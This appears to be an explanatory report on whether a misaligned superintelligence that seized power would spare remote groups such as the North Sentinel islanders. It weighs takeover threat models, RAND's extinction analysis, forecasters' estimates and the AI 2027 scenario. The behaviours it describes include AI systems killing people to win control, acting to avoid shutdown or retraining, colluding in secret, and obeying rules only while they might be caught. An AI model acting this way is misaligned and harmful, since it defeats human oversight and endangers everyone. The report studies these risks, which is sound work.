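# Would a superintelligent AI leave remote human communities alone?

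## The question and the ideas it depends on

For nearly twenty years, people who study the dangers of advanced AI have argued about whether anyone would survive if a machine far more capable than humans took control of the world. Most of the argument is about humanity as a whole. A narrower question is whether small groups living far from the machines would survive, such as islanders, forest peoples, the winter crew of a polar station or a farming community that grows all its own food. They own little that an AI would want and have no means of opposing it, so it is natural to suppose that it would leave them alone.

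The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, make that supposition about as plausible as any community could. Perhaps 50 to 200 of them live on an island roughly the size of Manhattan, and according to National Geographic no visitor has mapped its interior or held a conversation with them. Outsiders do not know what language they speak or what they call themselves. They hunt wild boar, collect honey and turtle eggs, and fish the lagoon from canoes, but do not farm. After the 2004 tsunami, the Indian government sent a helicopter to check whether they had survived. The islanders shot arrows at it, according to UCSB Geography's *The Most Socially Isolated People on Earth*.

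Suppose an AI took over the world, and a century later the islanders' descendants still lived on the same island in the same way. Several conditions would have to hold for this to happen. The islanders would have to survive the takeover itself, so no stray fisherman could bring an engineered disease ashore, and no war could darken the sky for years. Once in charge, the AI would need either no reason to remove them or some reason not to. The sea would have to stay cool enough for fish and turtles, and the forest would have to get enough sunlight. The AI would also have to leave the island alone, which means not building there, not moving the people somewhere safer, and not trying to improve them. Any one of these conditions could fail even if all the others held.

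The islanders' isolation depends partly on India, which bars outsiders from coming within five kilometres of the shore and patrols the water. The patrols do not always work. AFP's *Inde* (2026) describes an American influencer who landed in April 2025, filmed a video, and left a coconut and a can of fizzy drink on the beach. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), Manish Chandi, who has worked with the region's tribal communities for decades, says that illegal fishing, huge development projects and ill-informed welfare policy threaten the archipelago's peoples. The islanders also use materials from outside, hammering arrowheads out of iron from shipwrecks. An AI takeover would presumably end the patrols, the illegal fishing and new shipwrecks.

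### Terms and scope

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and engineering. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. A takeover happens when AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power over the world. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, excludes from its definition of takeover cases in which AIs gain their power by paying humans for it and then largely keep their side of the deal. It also excludes worlds where uploads (people's minds copied from the brain and run on computers) hold an appreciable share of the power.

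In this debate, indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. That is stricter than the everyday meaning. Someone who says he is indifferent to snails will usually still step around one on the path. A system that did as much for people would have what this report calls slight care, a motive to help existing humans that justifies using only a tiny share of its resources, such as a billionth. A misaligned system need not be indifferent. Greenblatt thinks an AI might be misaligned enough to seize power and still care a little about the people it had disempowered. This matters because sparing people might take very few of the system's resources, so even slight care could be enough.

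The question also assumes that no human controls the system. If a government or company did, the islanders' fate would depend on what those people wanted, which is a matter of politics. A system that served humans well would raise a different question, whether to intervene in such a community's life at all. People already disagree about this. In Adevărul's *Avertismentul antropologului care a contactat un trib izolat din India*, the anthropologist Anstice Justin argues for controlled contact to protect the islanders, while the campaign group Survival International answers that the islanders have made it clear they do not want any contact.

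### Atoms, goals and resources

The debate goes back to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat superintelligence as a danger. In a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that could build its own machinery very fast and eventually rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He wrote that such an AI would neither hate you nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...".

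Taken literally, the remark gives little reason to fear for North Sentinel, whose whole population weighs about ten tonnes at most. It has more force if applied to whatever keeps people alive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that an AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson swarm) would freeze the Earth's living things without touching them. He adds that living matter can also be burned for fuel. He estimates that burning a square metre of it would release about ten times the energy that sunlight supplies to the same area in a day, though he says he is working from memory and hasn't rechecked the figure. That is only ten days' worth of sunlight, but Soares argues that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the forest. It can take both, as long as the forest yields more energy than it takes to collect.

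This argument rests on two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Nick Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard version. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that a machine could have any amount of that skill and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The thesis could hold even if there are moral facts, such as that it is wrong to wipe out islanders, and even if those facts move anyone who fully understands them. A system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Bostrom adds two modest caveats. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to have complicated goals, and one that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent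 for long.

The other premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals, however odd, are easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals. Bostrom lists several instrumental goals, which an agent has reason to pursue because they help it achieve nearly any other goal: continuing to exist, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring more matter and energy. He sees no obvious point at which an AI would stop acquiring resources. Once it can build a space probe that copies itself, a single successful launch gives it access to much of the observable universe, so even resources of marginal value become worth collecting. A system that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could still use more machinery to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Rivals can interfere, which gives the AI a reason to eliminate potential threats. Bostrom writes in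 a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

These premises establish less than people sometimes take from them. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of it in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and he too starts by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. That leaves open how likely it is that the systems people build will have no concern for people, and it allows for a superintelligence that values the Sentinelese above everything else. Bostrom does think that a simple goal such as computing the digits of pi is probably easier to build in than a concern for human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of the premises he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that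 AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest of the orthogonality premise too full of jargon to judge. One can accept that AIs are not automatically nice and still think it quite likely that an AI would be a little bit nice.

Bostrom says instrumental convergence lets us predict that an AI would pursue resources and safety, but not the particular actions it would take to get them. He also warns that an agent facing other agents of similar power may reason in ways that nobody yet understands well.

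The argument from rivals applies much less to a remote community than the argument from resources does. Soares argues that a superintelligence could have a reason to remove humanity even if it had no use for our atoms, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and it may be easier to get rid of them than to watch them forever. That is a serious consideration for engineers in California, but it hardly applies to people who fish with bows and spears. The argument from resources still applies to them, since North Sentinel has sixty square kilometres of land and tropical sunlight regardless of who lives there.

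### Ways of surviving

A community might survive an AI takeover because the AI spared, tolerated or overlooked it. To spare people is to keep them alive on purpose. India, for example, currently spares the Sentinelese by paying for boats to keep others away. To tolerate people is to know about them but find them not worth acting against, as a farmer might leave a wasps' nest in a far hedge. To overlook people is to never notice them.

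Being spared, being tolerated and being overlooked protect a group against different things. An AI that spares a group has a reason to change its other plans when they would harm the group. An AI that merely tolerates a group has no such reason, just as the farmer leaves the wasps alone only until he wants the hedge. Being overlooked protects people only from deliberate attack, because an AI that doesn't know they exist won't take care to avoid harming them.

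What survives matters just as much. Humans might survive somewhere, a given community might survive, or that community might be left intact, meaning alive, on its own land, and with its way of life unchanged by the AI. Writers on the subject often settle the question about the species and give the impression that they have also settled the two about communities.

Definitions of human extinction differ on whether a few small surviving communities are enough for humanity to count as surviving. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, from AISafety.info, notes that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, counts an outcome as extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If the Sentinelese and a dozen peoples of similar size were the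 only humans left, all living as before, humanity would be extinct by the tournament's definition but not by Greenblatt's.

Humanity could also survive without remote communities being left alone. Greenblatt describes an AI with a very small motive to keep people alive. It boils the oceans and destroys the living world, but houses humans in a shelter or runs them as uploads. The Sentinelese might survive too if the AI collected them, but they would lose the lagoon where they fish and the forest where they hunt. If the AI sheltered only a few thousand city dwellers, the Sentinelese would die in the heat even though the species survived.

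Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would take an AI more resources than keeping human bodies alive, and that keeping bodies alive would take more than uploading people. If he is right, the weaker an AI's motive for sparing people, the more likely it is to save them in a form that ends their way of life. He counts an upload as a survivor only if the person consents or would consent on reflection. That test seems hard to apply to people whose language no outsider speaks, though a superintelligence could presumably learn it.

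### Two periods of danger

A remote group would be in danger during two periods. The first is the takeover, when the AI might kill people to help it win. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts by other AIs could kill many people along the way, and that an AI without complete dominance might keep killing afterwards to secure its position. The second period is industrial expansion, the rapid growth of the AI's factories, power plants and computers, first on Earth and then in space. This expansion could kill people even if the AI did not target them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

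Remoteness helps a great deal in the first period. Forecasters in the tournament argued that killing nearly everyone is extremely difficult, because large populations already live in remote and harsh places that a nuclear or biological attack might not reach. An AI might not want to hunt them down unless they started rebuilding civilisation. Unlike most of these populations, the Sentinelese need no deliveries of food or fuel, so the collapse of world trade would not starve them.

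AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, accepts most of this but denies that remoteness would help for long. A bomb's damage is limited by its blast radius, and a pandemic's spread by people with antibodies. A growing industrial civilisation meets no comparable limit until it begins to run short of matter and energy in the solar system. All the energy it uses eventually becomes waste heat, which the planet must radiate into space. If it covers the Earth with data centres and power plants, that heat warms the air everywhere, including over North Sentinel. Remoteness gives little protection against a hotter atmosphere or a shortage of sunlight.

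Self-sufficiency may even become a weakness. People who live off one reef and one forest cannot import food when the reef dies, and they have no sealed buildings to retreat into. The 2004 earthquake raised parts of North Sentinel by as much as 2.1 metres, according to EBSCO, and left several of its coral reefs permanently above the waterline, where they died. The island's isolation did not protect them. The Sentinelese survived, but the earthquake was a single shock that spared the forest, while industrial expansion would keep changing their surroundings for as long as it continued.

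All this assumes an AI that wants to grow and does not care who is in the way. AISafety.info allows that people could survive if the system cared about them just a little, perhaps as part of some deal. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might also have no wish to expand rapidly, but he does not think this would help much. Unless the AIs coordinated or fought over it, he argues, one system that wanted growth and had a share of the power would be enough to start the expansion. He adds that even an AI with no interest in growth might kill people as a side effect of whatever else it was doing.

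## Whether an attack on humanity would reach remote groups

### Why a takeover might involve killing

An AI that wants power does not need anyone to die. Conquerors usually try to break a country's resistance and then rule the people who remain. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a public awareness group, gives the Netherlands as an example. In 1940 German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the country of nine million surrendered. At the same rate, about one death for every 8,000 people, today's world would surrender after roughly a million deaths. That is probably a low guess, since other countries have held out far longer, and the Observatory grants that one could call the Dutch less than brave. Even so, an AI strong enough to force a surrender could leave almost everyone alive.

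An AI has more reason to kill people when it cannot count on them to surrender. People who discovered what it was doing would try to shut it down or retrain it, and if they succeeded, it would achieve none of its goals. A team of forecasters, quoted in Rose Hadshar's summary of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, written with its organisers, points out that the United States keeps forces all over the world, underwater and to a small extent in space, and that Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan could fight as well. An AI that controlled a few data centres and some bribed or deceived helpers could not keep watch on all those people, but it would not need to if it could kill or disable most of them at once.

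A much stronger system could disable the missiles, cut communications, win over the generals, or build things faster than anyone could destroy them, so killing people would add little to its chances. A weak AI therefore has more reason to kill during a takeover than one that is sure to win. A superintelligence would usually be in the stronger position, but it might attack before it was sure of winning if its developers were about to replace it or another company's AI were catching up.

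The Sentinelese are no threat to an AI, so during the fighting they would be in danger mainly from weapons whose effects spread beyond their targets. A weak AI would be more likely to use such weapons because it would lack the means to choose its targets carefully.

### RAND's three cases

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines how far such weapons could reach. It poses and tries to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the hypothesis rested on the idea that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. The team asked only whether an attempt could succeed,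 not whether an AI would want to make one, and did not count a catastrophe that left enough people to revive the species. By that standard, the answer depends largely on whether an attack could kill the people who are hardest to reach, such as remote groups.

The team found nuclear weapons the least threatening of the three methods it examined. Nine countries together hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer writes, the explosions could not hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Fires in the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

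Scientists are less sure how cold and dark a nuclear war would make the world. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* describes a committee's review of the research. Most studies found that a large amount of smoke in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but their results differed on whether burning cities would send that much smoke so high. The committee also wanted more research on how the cooling would affect ecosystems and farming. This uncertainty matters more to a remote community than the number of warheads, because nobody would aim one at North Sentinel, but smoke high in the atmosphere could dim the sun there too. The islanders would have to live on whatever the forest and lagoon still produced, and they could starve even if humanity as a whole survived.

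The team took pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could revive the species. But the team concluded that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly 100% of those it reached. The main obstacle would then be communities that cut themselves off, and an AI would need some other way to deal with them. According to The Sociable, the team could not determine whether this made extinction likely, but would not rule it out.

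The figure of 800,000 is misleading when applied to a single island, because it amounts to one survivor in every 10,000 people. A city of a million would have about a hundred survivors. If the same disease infected everyone in a community of 200, and each person's chances were independent, there would be a 98% chance that nobody survived. A group that small would therefore depend almost entirely on avoiding infection.

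The Sentinelese would have an advantage in an outbreak because they already drive visitors away and would not need a warning to start isolating themselves. One tournament team argued that humanity would survive the most extreme bioweapon possible if a single uncontacted tribe isolated itself completely. But the Sentinelese would have to keep everyone out after the Indian patrols had stopped, when frightened people from nearby islands might be looking for somewhere to land.

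The remaining case is deliberate heating of the planet. The team did not think that an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to new places, even to the poles. The Sentinelese could hardly do that, because their canoes are for fishing in a lagoon. Some industrial gases, however, trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but was unsure what part AI would play in it. As with waste heat, distance would give no protection. The obstacle for an AI would be running a very large chemical industry without people finding out what it was for.

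From these cases the team drew four conditions for an AI to cause extinction. It would need to have extinction as an objective and to control the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles. It would also have to persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer says that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail.

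The need for maintainers is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome at present. Data centres need power stations, which need staff, so an AI that killed its electricians too early would probably lose power long before it reached the remote islands. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), this year's International AI Safety Report found that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, though Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

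### The forecasters' argument

RAND's doubts are close to those of many forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, about half were experts on relevant subjects and about half were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate about events in the near future. They worked alone and in teams over four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and good written explanations. For dates after 2030, when nobody could check the answers for a long time, they rewarded participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

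As 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains, the organisers asked about extinction and catastrophe separately. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
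|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Several teams defended low extinction forecasts by pointing to remote peoples. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara and put the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand, twice the extinction threshold of 5,000. Another wrote that tracking down enough people to get below the threshold would take so many resources that an AI would have to be explicitly focused on extinction, which is close to RAND's condition about objectives.

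The headcounts are weaker evidence than they look. Many people in the Sahara live in towns that depend on lorries for food and fuel, and would soon run short if the lorries stopped. The uncontacted tribes don't depend on lorries, but an attack could kill 4,000 of their ten thousand people and the remaining 6,000 would still be enough to prevent extinction as the tournament defined it. Dozens of small peoples could therefore disappear without changing the answer to the forecasters' question.

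The forecasters also seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe would be unusually likely to end in extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI by 2100 is about 18% of their median estimate for an AI catastrophe. The share is about 2% for nuclear weapons and below 1% for pathogens, which the organisers asked about in a separate survey. Dividing one median by another does not give a proper conditional probability, but the difference is large enough to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that it may reflect an AI's ability to hunt down survivors deliberately. If so, the same forecasters who thought remote people would be very hard to kill saw AI as the danger most likely to kill them anyway.

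It is hard to know which group to believe. The forecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower figures for extinction by 2100, 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But a good reciprocal score may only show that superforecasters, a small community whose members often talk to each other, are good at guessing each other's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The two groups did about equally well overall, so their record so far gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

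### An attacker with unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory published a reply a month after the RAND study. The Observatory complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than itself. Its most important objection was that an AI would probably take control first, which requires far fewer deaths, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In the comments below the post, someone told a sceptical reader that the AI would have billions of years.

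That reader had objected that the Observatory was moving the goalposts, since RAND had studied particular ways of causing extinction, and losing control to an AI would not make it easier to wipe people out with nuclear weapons. The objection describes RAND's study fairly, but many of the limits RAND found apply to an attacker who has to act quickly and against resistance. A system in lasting control would not have to hurry or overcome resistance.

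RAND's finding about nuclear weapons depends on the size of present arsenals, which could grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. If the world's industry grew by orders of magnitude, nuclear arsenals could grow by a similar factor, making a catastrophic nuclear winter much more likely. Living far apart would also protect people less if the attacker could strike repeatedly instead of only once. The finding therefore fails if the attacker has unlimited time. However, it is hard to see why an AI that already ruled the world would build a huge nuclear arsenal, unless it expected to fight other AIs.

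RAND's limit on pandemics also fails. RAND noted that isolated communities might never catch the disease, so an AI would have to take further action against them, but a system with centuries to spare could do that at any time. Survivors might develop some resistance to the disease in the meantime, but it would not protect them from anything else. The main obstacle to deliberate heating was the need to hide a vast chemical industry from human observers, and after a takeover those observers could not stop it.

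Until an AI had robots that could run power stations and make computer chips, it would have to keep many workers alive, along with the farmers who fed them. This would give the AI a reason to delay an attack, but it would not directly protect people on North Sentinel, because the AI's machines don't depend on their work.

The condition about objectives is weakened least by assuming that an AI has unlimited time. More time might enable it to kill everyone, but would not give it a reason to. RAND says that extinction by any of the three methods it studied would not be plausible unless someone intended it. For nuclear weapons and pathogens, that seems equally true whether an AI has a week or a billion years. If anything, an AI securely in control would lack the main motive that a weaker AI would have for mass killing.

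The claim about intent is less secure for heating. RAND argued that nobody could alter the climate on the necessary scale by accident, partly because they would have to hide it from people who would object. An AI in control could ignore those objections and might heat the planet as a by-product of its industry, without meaning to kill anyone, a case RAND did not study.

Forecasts of extinction are also higher over longer periods. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 there was artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. On that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts gave 6% and 7%.

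In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people worried about AI debated with sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Their estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years were closer, at 40% and 30%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because severe harm included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. Still, much of the disagreement seems to have been about how soon things would go badly wrong.

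### How many people a group needs

A group might survive an attack and still be too small to last. Conservation biologists define a minimum viable population as the smallest number that keeps the risk of dying out acceptably low over a fixed period, usually a hundred years. There is no single figure for humans because the number depends on the risk and period chosen.

A well-known rule of thumb is that a population needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety for the long term. Some biologists have since argued for doubling both numbers. The rule assumes that people pair at random and have roughly similar numbers of children. Real communities also include children, old people and people who never have a family, so the headcount has to be larger, often several times larger. A population with 500 breeding individuals would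 therefore need perhaps a few thousand people, about the number Vermeer gives for reviving the species. The tournament's 5,000 is similar, but the organisers needed a definite cutoff for settling forecasts, and 4,900 people living together could still survive.

The Sentinelese fall far below the long-term figure and may not even have 50 people of reproductive age, yet they survive. Nobody knows how long their numbers have been so low or how inbreeding may have affected their health, so their survival does not refute the rule. It does suggest that a group below the threshold faces a growing risk but will not necessarily die out soon. Part of that risk comes from chance. In a community of a hundred, a single storm could drown most of the people who fish, and a few years in which nearly all the babies were boys could leave too few mothers in the next generation.

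The thresholds also assume that survivors can find one another. Fifty groups of a hundred people who live on different continents and don't know about each other are not a breeding population of 5,000. But their separation makes it less likely that they would all die out together. If each group had, for illustration, a 1% chance of dying out in any given year, about 18 of the fifty would still exist after a century and about seven after two. Someone would almost certainly be alive somewhere, although any particular group would probably be gone.

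Having fifty groups would help much less if they all faced the same danger, such as a dimmer sun or a hotter ocean. A RAND report quoted in The Sociable makes a related point about larger populations. Even if enough people survived to sustain the species, they could still face a high risk of extinction, because they would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster.

### Living without supplies

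Remoteness doesn't protect people for long if they depend on deliveries. The winter crew of an Antarctic station is about as safe from a pandemic as anyone could be, since hardly anyone can reach it for months. But almost everything the crew eats or burns has come by ship or plane, and nothing they could live on grows outside. Once their supplies ran out, they would have to leave or die. About a thousand people spend the winter on the continent, spread over dozens of stations, and nearly all are working adults without their families. Even if they could all get together, they would fall short of a few thousand.

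A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water, and its reactor can run for years, but its food typically lasts only about three months. Its crew could stay at sea through the first wave of a pandemic but would then have to land somewhere, possibly among infected people. If the submarine carried nuclear missiles, it would also be one of the few remote places that an AI had a strong military reason to attack.

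People in bunkers have a similar problem with food. Astral Codex Ten expects people in bunkers or on remote islands to survive at least the explosions of a nuclear war, and probably any nuclear winter that followed. Those in bunkers would live on stored food, but they would eventually have to come out and grow their own, and would then depend on the same weather and soil as everyone else.

Islands with large populations could last much longer. Boyd and Wilson have studied islands as refuges from nuclear winter and other events that suddenly reduce sunlight, and have also considered the disruption of trade. An earlier study ranked 20 island nations as places from which people could rebuild a technological society, and put New Zealand second. Such a country has farms, power stations, engineers and far more than a few thousand people. It also relies on imported fuel, medicines and spare parts,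 so its people would have to change how they lived when imports stopped.

The ability to rebuild might be a disadvantage in an AI takeover, because engineers who could restore an industrial society could eventually become rivals that the AI would have reason to remove. New Zealand might therefore be a better refuge from a volcanic winter than from a hostile superintelligence.

A farming community that grows all its own food is better placed than a polar station, but may be less independent than it looks. Its members probably buy steel tools, salt and medicine, and perhaps diesel for a tractor. If they saved seed and kept working animals, they could carry on for years while their tools wore out. They might then have to learn to smelt iron, or trade with neighbours who could. A community that had already given up tractors would have less to relearn.

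Uncontacted peoples lose the least when trade stops. The Sentinelese would eventually run out of shipwreck iron for arrowheads, but they could presumably go back to bone or wood.

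## Whether survivors would be removed, tolerated or never noticed

If an AI had just taken control of the world, some people would still be alive, scattered across islands, forests and ice. They could no longer stop it. The usual argument that it would kill them anyway is that they might later build something that could stop it.

### The threat of a second superintelligence

Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. The first AI could let them live if it protected everything it owned against whatever they built next, or watched them closely enough to stop them. Soares expects both to be harder than killing them, because clever people would try to evade the surveillance.

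*Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the book's online supplement, points out that even an AI content with a single galaxy might see humans as a danger, because they could build a competitor for that galaxy.

How much this matters for a remote community depends on how close it is to building such a machine. As far as outsiders know, the Sentinelese have no electricity, no writing and no metal except what they salvage. To build an AI, they would have to start farming, so that some of them could specialise, and then learn to smelt metal, write, do mathematics, generate electricity and refine very pure chemicals. They would then need chip factories, which today rely on suppliers in many countries. The rest of humanity took roughly ten thousand years to go from the first farms to the first computer chip. The islanders could go faster if they learned from abandoned machines and books, but they would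 first have to learn to read a language that none of them speaks.

They would also need far more people. Walker, Flinn and colleagues report in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (2023) that Amazonian peoples have typically grown by 3–4% a year after contact with the outside world. At 3.5% a year, a hundred people would take nearly 270 years to become a million, and even a million is probably too few to run a chip industry. North Sentinel could not feed nearly that many, so the islanders would have to settle other land.

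Fields, furnaces and ports would be visible from orbit long before anyone made a chip, so an AI could check the island once every ten years and still have generations of warning. It would lose almost nothing by delaying any decision to kill the islanders.

Other remote groups would give less warning. The winter crew of a polar station includes engineers and has generators, radios and computers, though it could not make new chips and would run out of food. A farming community might know enough to repair its neighbours' abandoned machines. The most worrying survivors for the AI would be people in a bunker with a stored copy of another powerful AI. They would need only enough working chips to run it and might manage that within months, so Soares's argument applies almost fully to them.

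### Guarding people or removing them

In the comments on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could deal with the human threat using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and leave much less than a one in a billion chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it. He did not show how he reached these figures.

Another commenter responded to the point about surveillance, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with that person's own body. The commenter added that the AI would not have to invent anything, because it would already be running equally secure machines everywhere else.

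A rough calculation can test the commenter's claim. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, and a whole body uses about 100. If AI minds became as efficient as brains, five guards would use as much energy as the person they were guarding. Five guards for each of eight billion people would then need 800 gigawatts, about 4% of humanity's current energy use. An AI that had only today's power stations would notice the extra demand, and present computers are much less efficient than brains. But 800 gigawatts is only about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. The claim therefore fails for an AI that has just taken over but holds easily for one with a Dyson swarm. Christiano's figure does not depend on so much guarding, since an AI could also seize the chip factories and make sure that nobody built new ones.

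Guarding only the Sentinelese would take little power, even in the first week. Five guards for each of 200 people would use 20 kilowatts in total, about as much as ten electric kettles. An occasional satellite picture would work just as well, since the islanders are centuries away from being dangerous.

Even if leaving survivors alone took few resources, a truly indifferent AI would have no reason to do so if another option took fewer, and killing 200 people with drones might take fewer than watching them forever. Soares told his critics that his post was only about an AI of that kind. Christiano thinks that when the amounts are so small, even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh them. The two positions are compatible, because Christiano's claim that fear of a rival would rarely override slight care leaves open whether an AI that doesn't care at all would watch the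 survivors or kill them.

Much also depends on when the AI decides. Soares's argument is strongest in the first months or years after a takeover, when skilled people and working chips are still plentiful and the AI has few robots to watch them with. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find it hard to be sure humans were no threat without killing them. But a weak AI would send its few robots to data centres and military bases long before it sent any to an island without electricity. By the time it could spare drones for every island, it could also spare guards, and it would own the chips and factories that had made people dangerous.

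An extremely cautious AI might still remove the islanders. *Can the AI be satisfied* describes an AI that wants to defend something until the end of time. Such an AI might send a drone to kill them over a one in a billion chance that their descendants would someday build a rival. It might equally choose to watch them with a camera on the beach, which would reduce the danger almost as much.

Even if the AI chose to guard people, their communities might not be left intact. The commenter who proposed the guards imagined them also working as staff in a human habitat or retirement home. Soares thinks humans are unlikely to end up alive but confined to the solar system and held forever at a low level of technology. For the Sentinelese, being tolerated would probably mean something close to that outcome. They could keep fishing and hunting, and might never notice any restriction unless their descendants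 began to build an industry.

An AI that wanted energy would probably have much more reason to take such a community's land than to fear a rival there. Sunlight delivers an average of about 12 gigawatts to North Sentinel, around 600,000 times the power needed to guard its people so lavishly.

### Survivors in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, an AI kills most people and then hunts down the survivors. Misaligned American and Chinese systems secretly agree to replace themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, which serves the goals of both. By early 2030 its robots and factories have filled the industrial zones that governments set aside for them, along with large parts of the ocean. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and ice caps with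 factories and solar panels. Then it decides the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle and kills most of them with diseases released in major cities.

In the scenario, drones kill the survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. According to a footnote, this arguably means only a few people really died.

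The scenario does not mention islanders or forest peoples. Diseases released in cities might never reach these groups, but they do not seem to survive, since the scenario describes the stored genomes and brain scans as the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era".

It is not obvious why Consensus-1 goes after the survivors. It attacks humanity because people are in the way of its building, but someone in a bunker or on a submarine is hardly in the way. Soares's argument could supply a motive for attacking submarines, since they may carry nuclear missiles and always carry trained engineers, but that motive would not extend to the Sentinelese. The building would affect both the Sentinelese and the polar stations before the AI released any disease. Factories across large parts of the ocean could easily ruin the sea around North Sentinel, and solar panels on the ice caps would bring the AI's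 machines close to the stations.

Half a sentence in a story is weak evidence, even if its authors call the story their best guess. But it does show how little effort an AI might need to hunt down the last survivors once it had large numbers of drones and wanted to use them.

### Why an AI might hold back at first

The same scenario also describes years of restraint. Agent-5, the American system that later agrees to the merger, mostly follows the rules and breaks them only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. According to a footnote, it cares much more about reliability than speed. Starting to colonise space a few years late would lose it only a tiny fraction of the universe it could otherwise reach, but if it moved too early, humans might stop it permanently, because they would still have nuclear weapons and be better than it at acting in the physical world.

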